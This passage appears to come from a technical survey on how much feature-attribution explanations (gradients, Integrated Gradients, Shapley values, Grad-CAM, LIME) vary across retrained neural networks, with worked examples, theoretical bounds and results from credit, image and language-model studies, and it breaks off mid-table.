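Take the model f(x) = x₁ + x₂ and add a small, fast ripple to it:

h(x) = 0.01 sin(1000(x₁ − x₂)).

A sine lies between −1 and 1, so the ripple never changes a prediction by more than 0.01. At the point (1, 1), the ripple is 0.01 sin(0) = 0, so both models predict 2.

The derivative of h with respect to x₁ is 0.01 × 1000 × cos(1000(x₁ − x₂)), and the derivative with respect to x₂ is its negative. At (1, 1) the cosine is 1, so the ripple adds (10, −10) to the input gradient.

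With a reference of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients follows the path (t, t) to (1, 1). Along this path, x₁ − x₂ is always 0, so the ripple's gradient is always (10, −10). Each feature increases by 1, so the ripple changes the scores by (10, −10). The two changes cancel, so they can't be detected from the total.

Shapley values with the same reference use the ripple's value at only four inputs:

- h(0, 0) = 0
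- h(1, 0) = 0.0083
- h(0, 1) = −0.0083
- h(1, 1) = 0

If x₁ changes from 0 to 1 before x₂ does, the ripple rises from 0 to 0.0083. If x₁ changes after x₂, the ripple rises from −0.0083 to 0. The ripple therefore adds an average of 0.0083 to x₁'s attribution and, by the same steps, subtracts 0.0083 from x₂'s.

| At (1, 1) | Without the ripple | With the ripple |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 2 | 2 |
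| Input gradient | (1, 1) | (11, −9) |
| Integrated Gradients | (1, 1) | (11, −9) |
| Shapley values | (1.000, 1.000) | (1.008, 0.992) |

The point (1, 1) is an unusually bad case for Integrated Gradients. Along the path to (1, 0.5), the ripple's gradient changes sign many times and almost cancels out, so the scores change by less than 0.01, although the input gradient at (1, 0.5) still changes by nearly 9 in each feature. But when two features are almost always equal, most real inputs resemble (1, 1).

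A ripple with a hundredth of the amplitude and a thousand times the frequency would change predictions by at most 0.0001 but the gradient by as much as 100. Two networks that predict alike can therefore have gradients that differ by any amount, unless something also limits how sharply the models curve.

Nothing in ordinary training favours this exact ripple, so the example shows what is possible without showing that it is typical. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) reports that researchers have altered networks to produce gradient attributions of their choice.

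### A bound for Shapley values

Suppose two models' outputs differ by at most e on every input that the explainer queries. Let v(S) be a model's output when the features in the set S come from the input of interest and the others come from a background input. The Shapley value of feature i is the average, over all orders of the features, of

v(S with i added) − v(S),

where S contains the features that come before i. Switching models changes each of these two outputs by at most e, so it changes their difference by at most 2e. An average of such changes can't exceed 2e either, and averaging over many background inputs doesn't alter this.

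Lin and colleagues prove the matching result for the full list of scores. With d features, the Euclidean distance between two models' Shapley values is at most 2√d × e. The same limit holds for the leave-one-out method, which removes one feature at a time and records the change in output. In the ripple example, e is 0.01 and the scores move by 0.0083, within the limit of 0.02.

The gap between the Shapley values of two features, i and j, also changes by at most 2e. If we pair each ordering of the features with the one that swaps i and j, most of the outputs cancel, leaving an average of terms v(S with i) − v(S with j). Two models can therefore rank a pair of features differently only if both score them within 2e of each other. If e is 0.01, a feature with a score of 0.30 stays ahead of one with 0.25, but features with scores of 0.030 and 0.025 may swap.

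### Inputs that the training data don't constrain

The bound requires agreement on every queried input, and most of those inputs may be unrealistic. With ten features and one background input, exact Shapley values use 2¹⁰ = 1,024 inputs. Only the input of interest and the background input are sure to be real. The other 1,022 mix features from these two, so they might pair the perimeter of one tumour with the area of another, and the training data has no examples of what to predict for them.

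Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal in all real data. The models x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ then make identical predictions on every real input. But with a reference of zero, their Shapley values at (1, 1) are (1, 1) and (2, 0), because the method also queries (1, 0), where the first model predicts 1 and the second predicts 2. Measured on a test set, e would be 0, but on the inputs the explainer queries it is 1.

Lin and colleagues give a bound that covers this situation. Suppose the models differ by at most e within some region, a share Q of the queried inputs falls in that region, and all outputs lie between −B and B. Once some features have been replaced, the average outputs then differ by at most

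eQ + 2B(1 − Q).

Two predicted probabilities can differ by at most 1, so 1 can replace 2B. If e is 0.01 and Q is 0.9 for every set of replaced features, the outputs can differ by up to 0.109 and a Shapley value by up to about 0.22. If all the queried inputs were in the region, the limit for the Shapley value would be 0.02. Retrained networks seem to agree less on artificial inputs, as Somepalli and colleagues found when they compared classifiers at points between real images.

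One alternative is to draw the replaced features from their distribution given the features that stay. The models are then queried only on realistic inputs, so they only have to agree on those. In an experiment with logistic regression on synthetic data, Lin and colleagues confirmed that this method was less affected by differences between models that agree on realistic inputs. They note that the conditional distributions are hard to estimate and that the explanations can become more sensitive to small changes in the input.

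The method also changes what the explanation is about. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal and have mean zero, both x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ now get Shapley values of (1, 1) at the point (1, 1). The explanations agree, but x₂ gets half the credit in 2x₁, a model that ignores it. That may suit a researcher studying the data, but it would mislead someone auditing the model.

### Gradient variance in the lazy limit

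For infinitely wide networks in lazy training, it is possible to calculate how much the gradient varies across seeds. The trained function, given earlier, is

f(x) = g(x) + q(x)(Y − g(X)),

where g is the network's initial function, X and Y are the training inputs and targets, and q(x) comes from the neural tangent kernel. If ∂ stands for the derivative with respect to one feature of x, then

∂f(x) = ∂g(x) + ∂q(x)(Y − g(X)).

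The mean across seeds is ∂q(x)Y, and the variance is

Var ∂f(x) = Var ∂g(x) − 2∂q(x)Cov(g(X), ∂g(x)) + ∂q(x)C(X,X)∂q(x)ᵀ,

where C is the covariance of g. Training can lower the variance of the slope at x only if that slope was correlated, before training, with the outputs at the training inputs. If the initial function is removed, g is zero and so is this variance.

The network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and a single training example again gives simple numbers. Consider the slope of the output as the new input rotates towards the training input. If θ is the angle between them, the share of the slope's initial variance that survives training is

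1 − (1 − θ/π)² sin²θ + cos²θ/(4π²).

| Angle from the training input | Prediction variance that survives | Slope variance that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 0° | 0% | 103% |
| 30° | 23% | 85% |
| 60° | 65% | 67% |
| 90° | 92% | 75% |

Very close to the training input, retrained networks make almost the same prediction, but their slopes differ slightly more from network to network than they did before training. Fitting an example fixes the function's value at that input but leaves its slope largely free.

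Slopes in many other directions keep all their initial variance. In a fully connected network, q(x) and C depend only on the lengths of the inputs and the angles between them. A tiny step at right angles to x and to every training input changes none of these, to a first approximation, so training does not affect the slope in that direction. With d features and n training examples, there are at least d − n − 1 such directions. For 100 training images of 784 pixels, that is at least 683. If the training inputs span the whole input space, there are no such directions and this argument does not apply.

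### What ReLU kinks do to the gradient

A ReLU network of finite width is piecewise linear. Its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the boundaries, where a hidden unit switches on or off. Before training, these jumps become smaller and more numerous as the width grows, and in the infinite-width limit the gradient changes continuously.

Training brings kinks back because the tangent kernel includes the slope of the ReLU function, which jumps from 0 to 1. The trained function therefore generally has a corner at each training input. In the single-example network, q is about 1 − θ/(2π) for small angles on either side of the training input, so the function has no gradient at the input itself, and the table starts just above 0°.

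At finite width, the output of the linear approximation used to study lazy training also jumps at inputs where a hidden unit of the untrained network switches on or off. The real network's output is continuous, so the approximation's derivative is not a safe substitute for the network's.

### Which steps have proofs

Differentiating the wide-network formula assumes that when a network's function approaches a limit, its gradient approaches the gradient of that limit. The ripple shows that this doesn't always happen. Mathematicians have proved that it does for networks with random weights, but the main theorems about training are about outputs, not gradients.

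*Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks* (Favaro, Hanin and colleagues, 2023) bounds how far the distributions of a random network's output and its derivatives are from their infinite-width limits. Under mild conditions, the gap for a network of width H is at most proportional to 1/H for a single input and to 1/√H for a fixed list of inputs. For smooth activation functions, the paper also bounds the largest gap anywhere in a bounded region, including for derivatives, and this bound shrinks as H to the power −1/8. For ReLU, the results cover first derivatives at individual non-zero inputs.

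This kind of convergence doesn't make retrained networks agree. The distribution of gradients becomes more predictable as networks get wider, but different seeds still give different gradients from that distribution. Favaro and colleagues calculate that, with a standard ReLU initialisation and d input features, each component of the gradient has a limiting variance of 2/d, so the total over all features is 2 at any depth.

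Kim and Yang (2023), in *An Infinite-Width Analysis on the Jacobian-Regularised Training of a Neural Network*, prove that the output and the gradient of a random network converge together. They also show that the covariance between slopes at two inputs is the mixed second derivative of C, which we used to calculate Var ∂g(x) above. Their proof requires activation functions with smooth derivatives, so it excludes ReLU. They then analyse lazy training, but with an added penalty on the gradient at the training inputs, and their final theorem bounds only the error of the output at a new input.

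For ordinary training, the bounds from Lee and colleagues and from Kobayashi and colleagues cover the networks' outputs. Even these bounds are not easy to make explicit, and *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (2025) describes rigorous error bounds for trained finite-width networks as scarce.

| Network | Outputs converge | Input gradients converge |
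|---|---|---|
| Random weights, smooth activation | Proved | Proved |
| Random weights, ReLU | Proved | Proved at individual non-zero inputs |
| Lazy training with a gradient penalty, smooth activation | Proved, if the initial output is small | The theorem doesn't bound them at new inputs |
| Ordinary lazy training | Proved | The theorems above don't cover them |

Recent work still concentrates on random networks. *High Probability Derivative Bounds for Random tanh Neural Networks on a Hypercube* (2026) bounds the size of their derivatives at finite width. *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (2026) distinguishes convergence at a fixed set of inputs from convergence of the whole function. This distinction matters for Integrated Gradients because it uses gradients along an entire line of inputs.

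The missing step looks achievable for smooth activations. If a trained network stayed within e of its linear approximation throughout a region, and the second derivatives of their difference stayed below M, their slopes would differ by at most about √(2eM) away from the region's edges. With e proportional to 1/√H and M fixed, this bound would shrink as H to the power −1/4. But a proof would have to show that both conditions hold during training, and no such M exists for ReLU networks.

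### Evidence from credit and insurance models

Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, distinguish three ways in which equally good models can differ for the same person:

- They can predict different risks.
- They can have different gradients, which affects explanations based on feature importance.
- Their decision boundaries can be in different places, which affects recourse, or advice on what to change to get a different decision.

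Two models might give an applicant the same predicted risk and the same gradient but different counterfactual explanations. If their risk functions curve differently further from the applicant's current data, an extra £2,000 of income could secure a loan under one model, while the other would require an extra £5,000.

Brunet and colleagues trained 200 small networks on artificial data with two features, changing only the seed, and kept the best 3%. Their validation accuracy ranged from 93.3% to 93.6%. At some points these networks agreed closely on the prediction while their gradients pointed in very different directions. The nearest decision boundary also moved considerably in some cases, but they did not measure the effect on recourse in real data.

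For the main experiments, they used three public datasets, covering missed credit card payments, serious loan delinquency and car insurance claims. They tried 408 combinations of model type and settings on each dataset, using logistic regression, ordinary neural networks and a ResNet designed for tables. With three seeds each, that made 1,224 models per dataset, from which they formed two groups:

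- **Seed only:** 100 copies of the best combination, trained on the same data with different initial weights and batch order.
- **Mixed models:** the best 36 of the 1,224 models, which could differ in type, settings, seed and training split.

They computed Shapley values for 1,000 people outside the training data, with 100 randomly chosen people as the background. Every model got the same background and the same random samples, so the explainer's randomness can't account for the differences. The table gives the chance that two models from a group disagree about one person. Two top-three or top-five lists of features count as different if any feature or its sign differs.

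| Dataset | Group | Different top 3 | Different top 5 | Opposite sign for a top-5 feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | Seed only | 51.1% | 67.2% | 9.3% |
| Credit card | Mixed models | 79.4% | 90.3% | 54.9% |
| Loan delinquency | Seed only | 35.6% | 47.1% | 10.4% |
| Loan delinquency | Mixed models | 59.9% | 69.8% | 29.0% |
| Car insurance | Seed only | 43.4% | 60.9% | 0.6% |
| Car insurance | Mixed models | 76.6% | 89.2% | 23.6% |

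Decisions were much more stable. When the system accepted half of all applicants, two models gave different decisions in 4.35% to 12.7% of cases, depending on the dataset and group. These rates aren't directly comparable with those in the table, since a single swap between two features with nearly equal scores is enough to change the top five. A change of sign is more serious, because an applicant could be told that existing credit lines counted against them under one model but helped them under another. Changing only the seed rarely reversed a sign in the insurance data, but did so for about one pair in ten in the other two datasets.

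When Brunet and colleagues used a single average applicant as the background instead of 100 people, disagreement in the seed-only group rose on all three datasets. For the credit card data, the share with a different top three reached 72.1%. This may be because no real person resembles the average applicant. Brunet and colleagues represented each category as a separate yes-or-no feature, so the average applicant has a fraction of every education level.

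They then tested whether variation in a person's predictions gives warning of variation in the explanation. For each person, they measured

entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions,

which is high when models confidently disagree. On the credit card and insurance data, its rank correlation with explanation agreement was between −0.17 and 0.23, so it was almost useless as a warning. On the loan data it was between −0.34 and −0.58, which means that people with less certain predictions also tended to have less stable explanations. A lender therefore can't assume that an explanation is stable because the prediction is.

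Brunet and colleagues also worked out when a Shapley value can change sign in ridge regression. Feature k's Shapley value is its weight times its value, taking the mean of the feature as zero, so the sign flips only if the weight does. Among all models whose loss is within ε of the best, the weight of an independent feature can range over an interval of width

2√(ε / (average of xₖ² + α)),

where α is the strength of the ridge penalty. The interval gets wider when the feature is correlated with another. For two features with variance 1 and almost no penalty, a correlation of 0.98 makes it about five times as wide. Contradictory explanations are thus most likely for correlated features whose best weight is close to zero.

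### Fewer good models, but less agreement

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, found that explanations don't reliably disagree more when training produces more models of nearly the best accuracy. They trained groups of 100 networks, and in each group varied the initial weights, the order of the data, the dropout masks (which randomly switch off units during training) or all three. For three tabular datasets they used networks with two hidden layers, and for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 they used ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier.

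On the tabular data, varying the initial weights generally left the fewest models close to the best accuracy, because accuracy varied more than it did when the data order or dropout masks changed. On a dataset of spoken letters, with a batch size of 32, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.6 percentage points across initial weights, 1.2 across data orders and 0.9 across dropout masks.

Yet those fewer models disagreed more. Apicella and colleagues measured the share of test inputs on which at least two near-optimal models predicted different classes, and it was usually highest when the initial weights varied. Adding models cannot lower this share, so the smaller number of models does not explain the greater disagreement. They also compared attributions for pairs of models that predicted the same class, using input gradients, Integrated Gradients and two other methods. The overlap between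 the most important features was generally lowest when the initial weights varied, alone or together with everything else.

This fits the analyses of linear models and lazy training, except that data order also changed these networks' attributions to some extent, while it has no lasting effect in those analyses.

The pattern was weaker for images. Apicella and colleagues suggest that chance overlap may be more likely there, because the top 10% of a CIFAR-10 image contains about 307 values. But two random selections of 10% share a tenth of their features on average, regardless of how many features there are. They also suggest that convolutional networks learn similar visual features on every run, which is more plausible, but this experiment didn't test it.

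The tabular and image networks also differed in their parameter-to-output ratio. The published dimensions give a ratio between about 1.6 and 6.7 for the tabular networks. ResNet-20, with roughly 270,000 parameters, has a ratio of about 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on Fashion-MNIST. Because the architecture and the type of data also changed, these results don't show that the lower ratio caused the weaker effect on images.

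## Do attributions vary less across retrains in larger networks?

Woerl and colleagues found that making small image classifiers wider made their input gradients more repeatable across retrains, while adding layers made them less repeatable. Both changes add parameters, so the effect of enlarging a network depends on whether it is made wider or deeper. Comparisons of standard architectures and language models show no clear trend with size, but most of them change the architecture, the data or the attribution method as well as the number of parameters.

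### Width, depth and nonlinearity

Woerl and colleagues ran this test on Fashion-MNIST, with 48,000 training images and 12,000 validation images. Their simplest network had one layer of 3 × 3 filters followed by a linear classifier. They varied the number of filters from 4 to 128 and the number of convolutional layers from one to four. They also compared versions with and without ReLU units, and with and without max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch of a feature map. For each combination they trained 20 networks from different initial weights and averaged the SNR of the input gradients over the validation images.

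The SNR rose with the number of filters in every architecture, and the curves looked roughly proportional to √H, where H is the width. This matches the 1/H rate that theory and experiments give for the variance of predictions. If the mean gradient stays the same while its variance across runs falls as 1/H, the SNR grows as √H. Going from 4 filters to 128 would multiply it by √32, or about 5.7. A network that started with an SNR of 0.3 would reach 1.7, and the typical cosine between two runs would rise from 0.08 to 0.74.

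The main theorems about trained wide networks cover outputs, not gradients, so this experiment is useful evidence that averaging over units makes gradients more repeatable too. But the SNR alone doesn't show whether the noise fell or the signal grew. The networks also weren't matched for accuracy, so the wider ones may simply have learned more.

Adding layers consistently lowered the SNR, and adding ReLU units or max-pooling lowered it much more. Shallow networks with neither had the highest SNR. Without nonlinear units, each class score is a weighted sum of the 784 pixels plus a constant, however many filters the network has. The scores for all ten classes are therefore defined by only 7,850 numbers, which 48,000 images should nearly determine. These networks still became more repeatable as they got wider, which Woerl and colleagues take as a sign that training had stopped a little short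 of the best solution.

### How overparameterised were these networks?

Woerl and colleagues do not report parameter counts for these networks, but one can estimate them. Suppose every layer has w filters and keeps the maps at 28 × 28 positions. The first layer then has 10w parameters and each later one has 9w² + w. The classifier adds 7,840w + 10 if it receives every position of every map, or 10w + 10 if it receives only the average of each map. The training data fix 480,000 output values, which gives these parameter-to-output ratios:

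| Layers | Filters per layer | Classifier receives every position | Classifier receives averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.07 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 128 | 2.1 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.07 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 128 | 3.0 | 0.9 |

On either assumption, the narrowest networks had a ratio far below one, and the widest were probably not far above it. If the number of filters doubled from layer to layer, the largest network would have a ratio of about 13. The rise in SNR is therefore better evidence about the effect of moving towards the interpolation threshold, and perhaps past it, than about the effect of adding parameters to a network that already has many more than it needs.

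The estimates also separate the effect of width from that of the ratio. Going from one layer to four at 128 filters raises the ratio in both columns, but the SNR fell with depth, so a higher ratio didn't reliably mean more repeatable gradients.

Woerl and colleagues also do not report a dip in repeatability near a ratio of one. However, they trained on the original labels, and Somepalli and colleagues found only a slight dip in agreement without added label noise.

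### Standard architectures and attribution methods

Woerl and colleagues trained 30 copies each of three larger networks, VGG-19, ResNet-18 and ResNet-101, on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. VGG-19 is an older 19-layer design with very large final layers, and ResNet-101 is a 101-layer relative of ResNet-18. With ten classes, the standard version of VGG-19 has about 140 million parameters, ResNet-18 about 11 million and ResNet-101 about 43 million. The first row below gives approximate ratios from these counts, and the other rows give the average SNR for each attribution method.

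| | VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-101, CIFAR-10 | VGG-19, Imagenette | ResNet-18, Imagenette | ResNet-101, Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter-to-output ratio | 280 | 22 | 85 | 1,500 | 120 | 450 |
| Input gradient | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
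| Grad-CAM, last layer | 0.82 | 1.59 | 1.37 | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |
| Grad-CAM, earlier layer | 0.61 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| SHAP | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| LIME | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

(DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back to the pixels. SmoothGrad here averages Integrated Gradients maps, not plain gradients.)

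All six groups of networks were well past a ratio of one, but their gradients still varied more than they agreed across runs. Their SNRs were between 0.44 and 0.59, which corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.16 to 0.26 between two runs. The most overparameterised network, VGG-19, was not the most repeatable. It has about twelve times as many parameters as ResNet-18, but its gradient SNR was the same on Imagenette and lower on CIFAR-10.

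ResNet-101 had a lower gradient SNR than ResNet-18 on both datasets, which fits the finding that depth makes gradients noisier. But ResNet-101 had the higher SNR for SmoothGrad and LIME on CIFAR-10, and for Grad-CAM on Imagenette, so whether the larger network's explanations look more stable depends on the attribution method.

The training procedure also mattered about as much as the choice of network. When Woerl and colleagues trained 30 more ResNet-18s on Imagenette with plain stochastic gradient descent, the gradient SNR was 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a faster training method. This difference of 0.20 is larger than the gap of 0.15 between ResNet-18 and ResNet-101, and larger than the improvement from fixing the initial weights, which raised the SNR from 0.69 to 0.83. Woerl and colleagues call the two values similar, since their aim was to show that fast training hadn't caused the noise.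 Replacing one common normalisation method with another hardly changed the SNR (0.69 and 0.70).

Woerl and colleagues found that the SNR of the gradients differed between the ten Imagenette classes but did not correlate with the quality of the predictions.

### What the highest and lowest values mean

Only Grad-CAM had an SNR above 1, and part of its advantage comes from the format of its maps. For a ResNet and a 128 by 128 pixel image, the last-layer map has 16 values, compared with 49,152 in the input gradient. Standard Grad-CAM also replaces negative scores with zero. If the scores were independent normal noise centred on zero, this step alone would produce an SNR of about 0.7, because every feature would get a positive mean. VGG-19 and one of the ResNet-101 groups had SNRs close to this at the earlier layer, from 0.61 to 0.75.

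The value of 0.25 for SHAP on VGG-19 is barely above the 0.18 that 30 runs of pure noise would give. Subtracting the noise that remains after averaging lowers the 0.25 to about 0.17. Some of the noise in SHAP, LIME and SmoothGrad may also come from the explainers' own random sampling.

This correction affects how many networks one would need to average. In theory, averaging the maps of m independent runs multiplies the SNR by √m. Woerl and colleagues calculate that the SNR improves 5.5 times with 30 networks and seven times with 50, and conclude that averaging brings every value well above 1. For SHAP on VGG-19, averaging 30 networks would raise the measured SNR to 1.4, but the corrected SNR to only about 0.95. For the input gradients of ResNet-18, the correction is small, and averaging 30 networks would still bring the SNR close to 3.

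### Overparameterised networks with a consistency of zero

Watson and colleagues tested ResNet-18 to find out whether overparameterised networks also give inconsistent explanations after retraining. They trained several kinds of model on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, and fine-tuned DenseNet-121, a pretrained image classifier, to detect fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays. Between runs they changed the seed, the data order or the dropout rate. They scored consistency from 0 to 1 as described earlier, using a logistic regression to tell two runs' SHAP values apart.

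The ratio of parameters to training outputs is easy to estimate for three of the networks. The multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain fully connected network, has 784 inputs, hidden layers of 412 and 512 units, and ten outputs. This gives it 540,006 parameters, against 600,000 output values for 60,000 training digits. DenseNet-121 has about 7 million parameters, and the X-ray dataset has 77,483 images in two classes, including those kept for testing.

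| Model | Data | Parameter-to-output ratio | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | MNIST | not comparable | 0.944 | 94% |
| MLP | MNIST | 0.9 | 0.067 | 98% |
| ResNet-18 | MNIST | 19 | 0 | 99% |
| DenseNet-121, pretrained | Chest X-rays | at least 45 | 0.333 | 76% |

Watson and colleagues asked whether having many more parameters than necessary guarantees repeatable explanations, and the ResNet-18 result shows that it does not. The result doesn't show that extra parameters make explanations less repeatable, because the consistency score was already close to its minimum of 0. A consistency of 0.067 means that the logistic regression identified the right MLP about 96.7% of the time, and a consistency of 0 means that it was always right. Even a small but regular difference between the two runs can produce scores this low.

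Watson and colleagues also compared measures, and their results suggest this kind of saturation. For six pairs of convolutional networks trained on MNIST with different seeds, the classifier's accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 97.9%. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the distributions of the two networks' SHAP values on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 for the same pairs. The classifier's accuracy therefore barely varied between pairs whose divergence differed noticeably.

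GaborNet, a network with a single convolutional layer restricted to striped patterns, also scored 0, as the large network did. Watson and colleagues saw no real link between consistency and the size or depth of a network, but they could easily have missed one because most networks scored close to zero on their measure. DenseNet-121 scored higher, but this doesn't show that size helps, because that network started from pretrained weights and its explanations were for a different kind of image.

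Their explanation for ResNet-18 is that it learns most of the useful features but weights noise differently on each run. They add that an overparameterised model has more opportunity to pick up accidental patterns. Both ideas are plausible, but testing them would require comparing networks of one design at several sizes.

The support vector machine better illustrates what makes training repeatable. The kernel it uses here, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, is equivalent to giving the model infinitely many features. But its training problem has a single best solution and no random initial weights, so retraining produces nearly the same model. A very flexible model can therefore have repeatable explanations if its training procedure selects one solution.

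Extra parameters may also help when they belong to separate networks. On MNIST, an ensemble of ten ResNets scored 0.219, higher than any single network but far below the support vector machine.

### Retraining only the final layers

Pretrained image models can give very similar explanations across runs when most of their weights stay fixed. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, used six such models to predict people's authenticity ratings of AI-generated images. They kept the pretrained layers fixed and trained a small network, or head, to turn those layers' output into a rating. They trained ten heads for each model, varying the initial weights and the split of 1,367 images into training, validation and test sets. They then calculated the correlation between the runs' attribution maps for each image.

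| Pretrained model | Grad-CAM correlation | LIME correlation | Overlap of top 5% of Grad-CAM map | Correlation of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| VGG-16 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

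The maps from DenseNet-161 and EfficientNet-B3 were much less repeatable than those from the other networks, measured by the overlap (Jaccard similarity) of their top regions, even though the two networks' predictions were about as repeatable. Size doesn't explain the order, because although EfficientNet-B3 is the smallest of the six, DenseNet-161 is about as large as the standard Barlow Twins network, which had one of the highest correlations.

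The trained heads were themselves overparameterised. Each run had about 957 images for training, with one rating per image. ResNet-152 normally passes 2,048 features to its final layers, so even a head with ten units in its first hidden layer would have more than 20 parameters per training image. Explanations can therefore be very similar across retrains even when the trained part of a model has many more parameters than training images.

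This is partly because the feature maps that Grad-CAM combines were the same on every run here, so a new head could change only their weights. Suppose a layer has two maps over three regions of an image, (1, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, 1, 0). A head that gives them weights of 2 and 1 produces the explanation (2.8, 2.6, 0), and one that gives them weights of 1 and 2 produces (2.6, 2.8, 0). The heads weight the maps differently, but both maps cover the same part of the image, so the explanations have a correlation of 0.99.

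The coarseness of Grad-CAM probably contributes too. In experiments by Woerl and colleagues, ResNet-101 had a Grad-CAM SNR of 3.17 on Imagenette, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.91, even though every layer varied between runs. Coarse maps can therefore agree closely even when features change between runs.

The LIME values that Woerl and colleagues report correspond to cosines of about 0.27 to 0.50, well below the correlations of 0.76 to 0.88 with fixed layers. LIME scores regions instead of single pixels, but this was probably true in both studies, so it probably doesn't explain the difference. The fixed layers are a more likely reason, although the two studies also used different settings for LIME.

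The task could also matter. A model that predicts one rating has a single output to explain, while a classifier has a score for every class. People may also base their ratings on large, obvious parts of an image. The experiment didn't include fully retrained versions of the same models, so it can't separate the effect of the task from that of the fixed layers. Re Depaolini and Hasson also removed feature maps from each model when this reduced its error on the images they wanted to explain, which may have changed the agreement between runs.

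High agreement between runs of the same architecture did not extend to different architectures. When Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged each architecture's ten maps and compared the averages, the correlations were mostly low to moderate for Grad-CAM and low for LIME. A third method, which covers small patches of the image and records the change in the predicted rating, gave correlations near zero except between the two VGG models. Replacing a model with a larger one of a different architecture could therefore change the explanation, even if each architecture's explanations are stable across retrains.

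The VGG models also show that explanations can be stable even when a model relies on the wrong information. Their Grad-CAM maps had a correlation of 0.99 between runs. But once Re Depaolini and Hasson removed the effect of image quality, the models' predictions had almost no correlation with people's authenticity ratings (0.01 for VGG-16 and 0.03 for VGG-19). The maps consistently marked what the models used to predict the ratings, which was mainly information about quality.

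### Fine-tuned language models

Explanations can vary across retrained models even when the models start from the same pretrained weights. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 200 copies of CamemBERT, a French language model with 110 million parameters, to distinguish news from opinion. They trained every copy on the same 8,000 press articles. The seed changed the initial weights of the classification head, the order of the articles and the units that dropout switched off.

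The explanations came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the units of each layer in turn until every word has a share. For two short news texts that the models classified in the same way, the correlations between explanations from different runs were 0.15 and 0.39 across all 200 models. Among the 50 most accurate models, the correlations were 0.18 and 0.47, with wide and overlapping confidence intervals, so selecting for accuracy made little difference.

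A reader could also see the disagreement. For one article, the attributions for two of the models emphasised punctuation, conjunctions and the openings of clauses. The attributions for a third emphasised nouns naming political actors, such as the government and the European Union.

The parameter-to-output ratio depends on which weights changed during fine-tuning. The 8,000 articles and two classes give 16,000 output values. If all of CamemBERT's weights changed, the ratio was about 6,900. Bogaert and colleagues describe fine-tuning as training the classification head, which would have about 592,000 parameters in the standard design. If only the head changed, the ratio was about 37. The higher ratio is more likely because their learning rate is typical of fine-tuning a whole model.

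The comparison with the image models depends on how much of CamemBERT changed between retrains. If the whole model changed, its varied explanations fit the idea that fixed layers kept the image explanations stable. If only the head changed, fixed layers aren't enough to keep explanations stable, and the attribution method or the task must also matter.

A follow-up paper, *A Question on the Explainability of Large Language Models* (Bogaert and Standaert, 2024), compared 100 of these fine-tuned models with a logistic regression that used 18 features of the text, such as the share of adjectives, quotation marks and first-person pronouns. The explanations covered 20 texts, ten short and ten long. For CamemBERT the SNR, here a ratio of variances, was about 0.25, which corresponds to a correlation between runs of about 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. This correlation lies between those for the two news texts.

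The logistic regression reached the same solution every time, so its explanations had no noise. Its signal was also stronger, meaning its scores differed more from word to word than CamemBERT's average scores did. CamemBERT's signal weakened as Bogaert and Standaert averaged more models, because different runs emphasised different words. The logistic regression was less accurate than CamemBERT, at about 89% compared with 96%.

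The logistic regression has 18 weights and a constant for 8,000 articles, or about 0.002 parameters per article. Its contrast with CamemBERT is not strong evidence that fewer parameters give more stable explanations, because ordinary logistic regression usually has a single best solution, while fine-tuning a transformer does not, and the two models required different explanation methods. Bogaert and Standaert conclude only that simple word-by-word explanations may suit simple models better, and they call for tests on other datasets.

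### Language models of several sizes

A master's thesis, *Attribution Methods for Explaining Transformers* (Bartička, 2023), offers a closer comparison of size. Bartička fine-tuned four sizes of BERT, a language model in the same family as CamemBERT, to classify sentences and phrases from film reviews as positive or negative. The training set had 61,647 examples, and therefore about 123,000 output values. Bartička trained five copies of each size and scored their explanations by whether the word with the highest attribution was the one human annotators had rated most positive, for positive text, or most negative, for negative text. The table shows averages and standard deviations over three copies from preliminary tests of each method.

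| Model | Parameters | Parameter-to-output ratio | Test accuracy | Match, Integrated Gradients | Match, KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-mini | 11.3 million | 92 | 86.5% | 0.416 ± 0.005 | 0.398 ± 0.006 |
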